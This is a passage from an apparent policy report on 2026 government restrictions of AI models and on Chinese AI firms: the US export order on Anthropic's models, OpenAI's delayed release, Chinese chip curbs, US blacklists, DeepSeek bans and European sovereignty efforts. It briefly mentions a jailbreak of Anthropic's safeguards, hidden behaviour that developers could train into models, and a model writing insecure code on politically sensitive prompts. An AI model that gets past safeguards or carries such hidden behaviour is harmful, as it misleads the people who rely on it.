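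The government has given much less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who did the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The news site Semafor reported that people in the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence supported this. Anthropic said officials never raised the suspicion with the company.

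The tests show that this jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. However, a variant could still have unlocked the underlying model's far greater hacking ability. The tests do not rule that out, and nobody could have been sure that Friday. A pause of a few days to check would have been defensible, but cutting off every foreigner for weeks over a result that Claude Haiku could reproduce is harder to justify.

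### Export law applied to a chatbot

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had previously used such letters mainly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the order's legal basis. First, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered British hospitals and Japanese students. Second, Fable 5's users never receive the model. Its parameters stay on the provider's servers, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic often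 warns.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's designation. But he noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

Going to court was a poor option for Anthropic because the export control statute exempts these decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Challengers can mainly argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the constitution. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

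### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington on the first weekend. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when it went offline, and it returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

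*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for the affected models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

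Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, which brings in much of Anthropic's revenue. The company promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and "a significant compute allocation" for government research. These commitments left Anthropic with closer ties to the civilian side of the government by the end of June, after it had refused the Pentagon's terms in February.

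The direct cost was probably modest. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and any that did could fall back on Opus 4.8. At its April run rate of $30 billion, Anthropic would earn about $1.6 billion in 19 days. If customers had cut their total spending by a hypothetical 5%, it would have lost about $80 million. The disruption to research could have mattered more, because Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to its best models, but the company has not published an estimate.

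Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, after private investors had valued it at $965 billion. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing. The ban hardly changed the central forecast, which stayed near $1.1 trillion, but it lowered the pessimistic forecast to about $627 billion. The pessimistic forecast recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the ban.

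### OpenAI's delayed release

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

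OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a leaked memo reported by The Decoder. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

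Officially, all this was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework under which developers may offer the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". But Anthropic's models were still offline when OpenAI received its request, so OpenAI could see what might follow a refusal. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

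Fable 5 came back eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6, so for about a week the restrictions favoured Anthropic over OpenAI. They also briefly reduced American competition for Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose models neither measure covered.

### Announcements and purchases abroad

European politicians reacted within days. According to Euronews (2026), Jordan Bardella of the French far right and the European Commission's spokesman both argued that countries without their own AI models will stay dependent on others. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool they were using. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

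Most of this was talk, and some of the policies that people linked to the order predated it. The European Commission had unveiled its package on technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, notes that the Commission had not settled how to finance it. Only about 10% of cloud contracts under the proposed rules would have to meet a strong European standard. Four days after the order, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but that is too soon to credit the order for the funding.

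Purchases changed much less. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while the models were still offline, quotes researchers who say that most European businesses choose AI for its performance and price. Siemens and Renault said they use American, European and Chinese models. This protects them if one supplier disappears, but it does not mean they are leaving American suppliers. Neither Nolan nor Raconteur names a customer that dropped Anthropic because of the order.

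At least one government instead strengthened its ties with Anthropic during the suspension. South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum on AI safety with the company on 18 June, and Naver, Samsung SDS and other Korean companies made deals with it, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*, a software vendor's news digest and so a weak source. The two sides had probably prepared the deals before the order, but the Koreans could have postponed them.

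### China's pressure over chips

Since 2025 Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that American export controls still allow, because it wants them to use domestic ones. Nearly everything known about this comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

In August 2025, Chinese officials sent companies letters asking them to justify buying Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, instead of local chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). In September, China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. The Financial Times initially reported that the instruction covered all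 of Nvidia's AI chips, but later withdrew the word "all".

Reports from January 2026 about the more powerful H200 conflict. As of 7 January, Beijing had reportedly asked some companies to halt their orders. A day later, Bloomberg expected approval within months for commercial buyers, but not for the military, government agencies or state-owned enterprises. The following week, customs officers told import agents that H200s were not allowed in, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. One source quoted by TradingPedia (2026) called it "basically a ban for now". Officials may have changed their minds, or each source may have known only part of the policy. The customs notice, also reported in MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026), is the closest of these to documentary evidence.

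These limits could have hurt Alibaba and ByteDance a lot. Each was reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 H200s (The Decoder, 2026). For developers short of computing power, waiting even a few months for that many chips would slow both research and service to customers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, that the training kept failing, and that DeepSeek delayed a model and went back to Nvidia for training. If that is right, it is the clearest case of Chinese official pressure delaying a frontier release. Beijing may still consider such delays worthwhile, since every order that moves to Huawei makes the country less vulnerable to later American controls.

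### Travel limits and the Manus order

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that people doing strategically important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Regulations on outbound investment, issued on 1 June and in force from 1 July, restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. These regulations support the idea that Beijing wants to keep AI staff at home, but they do not confirm that staff need approval to travel abroad. No model delay or lost investment has been credibly traced to the travel limits.

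The Manus case is much better documented. Manus makes AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, but it builds them on other companies' models and is not a frontier developer. It began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion in December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would look into the deal, and on 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) and other outlets reported. The published order was one line long and gave no reasons.

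Reuters reported that officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing in March and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). This account still rests on unnamed sources, but if true, it would help explain how Beijing could enforce an order against a Singaporean company and an American buyer.

Meta has about $70 billion in cash and can absorb the loss, though The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* says Manus was central to Meta's plans for agents. Chinese founders may lose more. Selling to a large American company is one of the main ways a startup's investors get their money back, and if Beijing can reverse such a sale after the company has moved abroad, investors should pay less for the next startup. This effect is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it.

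### Warning, law, appeal and length

| Case | Warning | Legal basis | Chance of appeal | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account; hours of talks by officials' | Private letter under export law, later leaked | Narrow | 18 days, and Commerce can reimpose it |
| US: GPT-5.6 | Talks before the release | A request, with no order | No order to appeal | 13 days |
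| China: Nvidia chips | Little or none reported | No published rule; customs notice reported | None visible | On and off from August 2025 to at least January 2026 |
| China: researchers' travel | Unknown | Approval rule unpublished | Unknown | No end date reported |
| China: Manus | Public notice 109 days before the order | Review of foreign investment on security grounds | None; the law makes such decisions final | Permanent |

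Anthropic had less warning than Manus, though most people would expect the opposite from the American and Chinese systems. The American process was more transparent, and its restrictions were shorter. Journalists obtained Lutnick's letters, Kessler had to answer hostile questions from both parties in Congress, and both American restrictions ended within three weeks. But a committee member complained that major policy now reaches companies through private letters instead of published rules, and a Chinese chip buyer could make much the same complaint.

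### Did good relations protect anyone?

OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause and had kept the White House informed about GPT-5.6 since before the action against Anthropic. Despite these good relations, it had to delay the model's release, though it was treated more mildly than Anthropic. The government requested the delay rather than ordering it, OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using, and GPT-5.6 launched two weeks later.

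Factors other than friendship explain some of that difference. OpenAI's model was not yet public, so officials could ask for a delay, whereas Fable 5 was already in use when Amazon called. OpenAI also had two weeks to learn from Anthropic's experience. Anthropic already knew the officials involved, since it had worked with the government on the June executive order and on testing Fable 5's safeguards.

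The Chinese state tends to control the same firms it supports, and closeness to the state may even attract restrictions. If Bloomberg's report is right, researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek need permission to travel because Beijing considers their work important. Officials also want these two companies, among other national favourites, to use Huawei's chips.

### Security or politics?

Many people saw the June order as another punishment of Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon. Two days after the order, Hegseth encouraged this view by posting that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

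Officials lifted the order after 18 days in return for a technical fix, and two weeks later restricted a similarly powerful model from a friendlier company. They would have had little reason to do either if they had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic. But if their decision had been purely technical, they would probably have given more weight to the fact that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and would probably not have applied the order to all foreigners. An administration official did tell Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which is a reason to treat Mythos differently but not a reason to think Amazon's finding was serious.

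Officials' security worry was probably real, since Anthropic had spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. Bad relations probably made their response harsher. One unnamed source told Axios that a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic had led to the order, and officials who already distrusted Amodei would have been quicker to see the company as unserious.

Motives in the Chinese cases are harder to judge because Beijing has explained so little. The January reports on the H200 provide some evidence, but it is mixed. Reporters heard about a ban only on the military and state bodies, which would suggest fear of American spying through the chips. They also heard that officials were considering a requirement to buy domestic chips alongside Nvidia's, which would suggest industrial policy. The Manus order came a few weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, so it may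 also have been a bargaining move, but the timing would fit equally well with a review that simply took four months.

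## How foreign governments, investors and customers react to state ties

The United States has blacklisted several Chinese AI firms over their state ties, many governments have restricted DeepSeek, and European governments want to depend less on American suppliers. Losing access to chips or capital can seriously harm a firm, but damage to its reputation seems to matter less than one might expect, partly because customers who distrust a Chinese developer can run its open-weights models without dealing with the developer.

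### What the two American lists do

A firm on the Pentagon's 1260H list loses the US military as a customer. A listing does not by itself impose sanctions or forbid trade with the firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). But Congress keeps adding consequences. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed firms, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*.

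Since January 2026, contractors may not use AI from a firm on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies in carrying out a Pentagon contract unless they get a waiver (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*). The rule depends on who developed the model, so a contractor can't avoid it by running Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers.

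A firm on the Entity List loses suppliers because they need licences to supply it, which the Commerce Department often refuses by default. The licence requirement also covers many foreign products made with American technology.

| | 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Pentagon | A committee led by the Commerce Department |
| Main effect | No Pentagon contracts, and a warning to everyone else | American goods and technology only under licence |
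| Proof required | US operations, plus ownership by, control by or affiliation with the Chinese military or certain government bodies, or a contribution to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so |
| Court review | Available, but deferential | Very narrow |
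| AI firms on it | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, Yitu | iFlytek, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii, Zhipu |

Neither list requires proof that a firm has sold anything to the PLA. In a lawsuit brought by the drone maker DJI, the Pentagon pointed out that a Chinese planning agency had recognised the company as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that 1,636 companies held and that brought tax breaks and subsidies. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit accepted this as sufficient evidence that DJI knowingly received the relevant kind of state help. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the evidence threshold "is not high".

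However, the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the judges sent that question back to the lower court. According to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), they held in a companion case that the Pentagon had relisted Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, without due process. The drug services company WuXi AppTec won an injunction against its listing the same month. Until then, the Pentagon had defended the list successfully, as WilmerHale noted in June.

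### The allegations and the denials

The Pentagon's published reasons for listing AI firms are short. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime have an indirect affiliation with the commission that oversees state-owned companies and an affiliation with the industry ministry. Tencent's entry is one sentence citing an indirect affiliation with the PLA. The notice does not explain any of these affiliations or mention any sales to the military.

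An affiliation with China's industry ministry proves little about a company's military ties, because the ministry regulates the country's internet and telecoms companies. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) points out that the Pentagon could in theory use military-civil fusion to justify listing almost any Chinese company with an American presence.

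In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets and given customer data to the authorities. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba said they were false.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the three large AI developers on the 1260H list, all deny military ties. Alibaba says it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu calls the suggestion "entirely baseless", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*. Tencent called its own listing in January 2025 "clearly a mistake". Public procurement records show PLA units asking for Qwen, but this does not disprove Alibaba's denial, because the units can use the open weights without the company's help.

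The Commerce Department gave more specific grounds for its listings. It listed iFlytek and SenseTime in the same October 2019 action over Xinjiang, so both listings concern police work rather than military work. It listed Zhipu for allegedly advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

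The lists are a poor guide to which developer's models the PLA uses most. PLA tenders name DeepSeek more often than Qwen, yet DeepSeek is not on the June 2026 version of the 1260H list, perhaps because a company must operate in the United States to be listed. Congress named DeepSeek separately in the law that keeps listed firms' AI out of Pentagon contracts.

### Share prices on listing days

Investors have money at stake, so their reaction to a listing is a useful estimate of what it will cost the firm. Economists measure it with an event study. They use ordinary trading days to estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and then calculate

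abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a is the share's usual daily drift and b is how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is the estimated effect.

Tencent's listing is the best case to study among the AI firms because it came as a surprise. Its Hong Kong shares fell about 7.3% on 7 January 2025, while an index of Hong Kong technology shares fell 0.9% (Gordon 2025, *Tencent loses billions in market value*). Assuming Tencent's shares would otherwise have matched the index, the abnormal return was −6.4%. Tencent lost over $35 billion of market value that day, and by this estimate the listing accounts for about $31 billion of it.

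The reaction was much smaller when the Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026. Shortly before the New York market closed, Alibaba's shares were down 1% and Baidu's 2.1%. The falls were probably somewhat larger relative to the market, because American technology shares rose that day. Alibaba also fell in Hong Kong the next day, when the local market lost 0.4%, according to TheStreet Pro (2026). Alibaba's shares often move by 2% in a day for unrelated reasons, so a 1% fall could easily be noise.

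Investors had known for months that the Pentagon was likely to add Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they thought the listing harmless. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had told Congress both companies belonged on the list. On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon published a list with their names and withdrew it within minutes. This "roiled" their shares, according to Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026). Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that the Pentagon reposted the list the next day and withdrew it again that evening.

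If a listing would lower a share price by L, and investors already think it will happen with probability p, the price falls by only (1 − p) × L when the listing is announced. For example, if the full effect is 6% and investors consider the listing 80% likely, the price will already have fallen by 4.8 points and will fall by another 1.2 on the announcement. Alibaba's listing could therefore have had a full effect as large as Tencent's, even though its shares fell only slightly on the day.

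Adding up the abnormal returns on every day when news of the listing came out would not isolate the listing's effect, because each of those days also brought other news. The White House memo about Alibaba, for example, appeared less than two weeks before Bloomberg's report. With only three large AI developers to study, the unrelated news would not average out.

In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an older list that carried harsher restrictions. Unlike section 1260H, the law behind that list let the president use emergency economic powers (DLA Piper, 2026). An executive order barred Americans from investing in listed companies, and Xiaomi's shares fell about 10% in a day. The Pentagon had relied on thin evidence, namely an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's work in 5G and AI. A judge blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi in May.

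Tencent's shares fell almost as much as Xiaomi's, even though Tencent faced no investment ban. Investors may have feared that one would follow. They still have reason to, since WilmerHale notes that the president must report to Congress on whether firms on the 1260H list qualify for a Treasury list that bars Americans from trading their shares. The chairman of the House China committee has also called for American exchanges to delist these firms immediately (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

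Share prices also cannot show how much of the harm from a listing comes from other people's caution. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia compared the designation to a "scarlet letter" and said Congress had created the list partly to warn others away. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, reported that Alibaba says it is losing backers in the United States, though the company has an incentive to say so because it is asking to come off the list.

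A law that took effect at the end of June stopped the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for firms on a US blacklist. *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all of Alibaba's lobbyists then dropped it. A source quoted in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) said instead that Alibaba fired dozens of them. On 26 October a judge blocked the government from enforcing the rule against companies that share Alibaba's lobbyists, but Alibaba remains on the blacklist.

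DJI's experience suggests that a company with a strong product can remain successful despite the label. After the Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022, the company lost two major American clients and sales to several state governments. But the D.C. Circuit cited testimony from 2025 that DJI still held 90% of the world's consumer drone market. AI developers face closer competition than DJI does, so their customers could switch more easily.

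### Funding, research and suppliers after sanctions

American sanctions in January 2025 did not stop Zhipu from raising money. In March 2025, investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million). Zhipu's revenue in the first half of that year was about 191 million yuan, four times the figure a year earlier. In January 2026 it raised about $558 million by listing in Hong Kong, and its shares rose 13% on the first day.

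MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, went public in Hong Kong a day later. It raised about $620 million, and its shares doubled on the first day. Investors may have marked Zhipu down for the sanctions, but the two businesses are also very different. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps abroad, while Zhipu sold mainly to Chinese organisations. Banks also set the two offer prices separately, and a big first-day rise can mean the offer price was too low.

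SenseTime had a similar experience when the Treasury announced a direct ban on American investment in the company in December 2021, days before it was due to list in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed its share sale, excluded American investors, and completed the sale before the end of the month, raising about $740 million compared with the $767 million it had planned. State-backed Chinese funds bought a large part of the offering.

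In both cases, money from the Chinese state helped fill the gap. That softens the sanction's effect but leaves the firm more dependent on the government whose influence worried US officials. It also makes a sanctioned firm's fundraising weak evidence of private investors' confidence.

Studies of larger groups of firms find clearer damage to research. *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of the targeted Chinese firms' patents. The effect came mainly from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that sanctions can harm research by cutting firms off from collaborators as well as components.

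*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper in Management Science, measured how far each country's patents build on the other's. It found that decoupling was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and market value for firms. These results are consistent with the World Bank paper because the two studies measure different things. A country's inventors can respond to separation by developing their own versions of foreign technology, even as the particular firms under sanctions get worse at research. More patents could therefore accompany a weaker competitive position, since a firm that has to reinvent a component gains a patent without getting ahead of its competitors.

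Restrictions on Chinese firms also hurt their American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that after Washington restricted exports to certain Chinese customers, their suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to the market, for a total loss of $130 billion. The suppliers did not make up the lost sales elsewhere. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not restricted, which supports the theory that a sanction on one firm can make foreign companies wary of other firms from the same country. Chinese restrictions can add to these losses. On 22 June 2026, Beijing announced export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response to the new 1260H list, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on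 Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

All of these estimates depend on the years they cover. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021 as American controls cut off its supply of phone chips, but by 2024 it had nearly returned to its 2020 peak. A study that ended in 2021 would have missed the recovery, and one that compared only 2020 with 2024 would have missed most of the fall.

The studies probably overstate how much the Entity List now disadvantages a frontier AI developer relative to its Chinese rivals. Under the country-wide chip controls, unlisted developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek also need a licence for Nvidia's best chips. Zhipu, which is listed, still loses access to less advanced products that its unlisted rivals are allowed to buy. But American controls now hurt these firms mainly because they are Chinese, whatever their ties to the military.

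### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of its becoming famous in January 2025.

| Government | Measure |
|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority blocked the service for Italian users in January 2025 |
| Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using it, from early 2025 |
| Australia | Banned it from federal government devices in February 2025 |
| South Korea | Several ministries blocked it; the privacy regulator suspended new downloads from February to April 2025 |
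| Germany | Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to remove the app |
| Czech Republic | Banned it from state administration in July 2025 |
| United States | The Navy, NASA, Texas and others banned it from early 2025; Congress later banned it from Pentagon contracts |

Most of these governments worried that Beijing could legally demand data stored on Chinese servers. Few relied on evidence that DeepSeek worked for the PLA, so the same objection would apply to a Chinese developer with no military customers. This is consistent with the break-even reasoning about shared distrust.

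The bans are also narrow. Most cover official devices or the app, and private companies in these countries can usually still use DeepSeek's models. The Czech ban exempts open-weights models that an agency runs locally without connecting to DeepSeek. South Korea let the app return after about ten weeks, once DeepSeek had changed how it handled personal data.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but only small shares in North America and most of Europe. It also estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions. Chatbot use is hard to measure across countries. DeepSeek is thus weakest where governments banned it, but people there can also easily buy ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Belarus.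 Availability and price could explain most of this pattern even if the bans had no effect.

Businesses and programmers have adopted Chinese models more widely than the app figures suggest. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 16% for American developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many competing models, Chinese open models handled 13% of the text on average over roughly that year and the months after it, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Downloads are a crude measure, since an automated system can fetch the same model thousands of times. OpenRouter's figures reflect actual use, but its customers are unusually willing to switch models.

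On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weights models because the models work well and are cheap and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they warn that removing them later would take years.

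The chairs had a reason to make the trend look alarming, and a list of examples can't show how large it is. But large companies in the country most suspicious of Chinese AI still chose these models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said publicly in October 2025 that the company's customer service system relied heavily on Qwen.

### Why open weights make distrust cheaper

Customers who use DeepSeek's app have to trust DeepSeek with their data and rely on the service staying available. If they instead download the weights and run the model on their own servers, or rent it from an American cloud company, DeepSeek never sees their data. DeepSeek and Beijing also cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

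Suppose a German insurer would save €2 million a year by replacing an American model with a Chinese one. It thinks sending customer data to China carries a 1% annual risk of a leak that would cost €500 million. The expected loss of €5 million a year exceeds the savings, so it keeps the American model. If running the Chinese model's open weights itself would cost an additional €500,000 a year but cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to €500,000. Switching would then save the insurer an expected €1 million a year.

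Some reasons for distrust remain even when users download a model and run it themselves. Developers can train hidden behaviour into a model, and nobody can yet inspect the weights well enough to rule it out. Chinese models also avoid or distort topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 model itself and reported in November 2025 that the model wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training, but an accidental security hole would worry a bank about as much as a deliberate one. Users can reduce these problems by testing the model and training it further, which they cannot do as freely with a model on someone else's server.

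Open weights help a distrustful customer more than they help the developer. In the example, the insurer pays for servers and electricity, but the Chinese developer earns nothing. If the insurer had trusted the developer enough to use its paid service, the developer would have had revenue to spend on its next model. Distrust can therefore cost a Chinese firm revenue even when its models are popular abroad.

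Alibaba can recover some of the value by selling cloud services to Qwen's users, and any developer that releases open models gains reputation and useful improvements from outsiders. But Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. To sell those models abroad, it has to persuade customers to trust its servers, so its state ties matter again.

### European distrust of American suppliers

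European governments have similar worries about American firms. In June 2025 the French Senate asked a Microsoft executive, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said he could not. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 a year later added the worry that Washington could cut off a service altogether.

Europe's rules mostly address the risk to data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing non-personal data. France's SecNumCloud certificate goes further by requiring protection from non-European law, which a company under American control cannot easily offer. Neither rule depends on whether the supplier works for the Pentagon, so OpenAI and Anthropic face the same legal objection even though they responded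 differently to the military.

European regulators have also blocked American AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was offline there for about four weeks until OpenAI made changes. The same authority acted against DeepSeek two years later, so its decisions do not simply reflect a judgement about China.

Some public bodies have replaced American software or plan to. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software in 2025, and the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs. The French government announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would switch from American video-call services to a French one by 2027. None of these purchases was for a frontier AI model, and all were small relative to the market. The European Commission's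 tender for independent cloud services, opened in October 2025, was worth up to €180 million over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, about 0.05% of what Europeans spent on cloud services in 2024.

American firms have responded by spending money to keep European customers. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany with its own staff and management, part of a planned €7.8 billion investment. OpenAI agreed to offer its models to German public bodies through a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, although the service still runs on Microsoft's technology. So far, distrust has mainly raised these companies' costs.

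Market figures show no broad move away from American suppliers. According to Synergy Research Group, European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and was still about 15% in mid-2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 70%. Sales at the French provider OVHcloud grew about 9% in the year to August 2025, much more slowly than the market as a whole.

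Mistral is the best candidate for a European winner. It told the Financial Times in February 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $14 billion. Mistral therefore gained very slightly on Anthropic, from about 2% of its revenue to about 3%, but Anthropic added more than 30 times as much revenue.

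Mistral markets itself partly on its independence from American law, which probably won it some contracts with governments and banks. But new products, support from the French state and a major investment from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML could each explain part of its growth. The February figure also predates the Fable 5 shutdown. A better test would compare Mistral's sales to European and non-European customers before and after June 2026, but Mistral is a private company and does not regularly publish that breakdown.

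## What surveys and staff protests show about military work

Staff can also react to a firm's military work by refusing to do it or leaving. Some, like the Taiwanese writer Future Lin, think this favours firms that are free to turn the military down, because talented researchers prefer to work there. Others worry that employees in open societies can veto military projects while their counterparts in China cannot. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has said the United States will be in trouble if its big technology companies turn their backs on the Pentagon. Neither claim has much evidence behind it so far. Many AI researchers say they oppose weapons work, but few have publicly quit over it, and their protests have seldom stopped a contract.

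### What researchers said before ChatGPT

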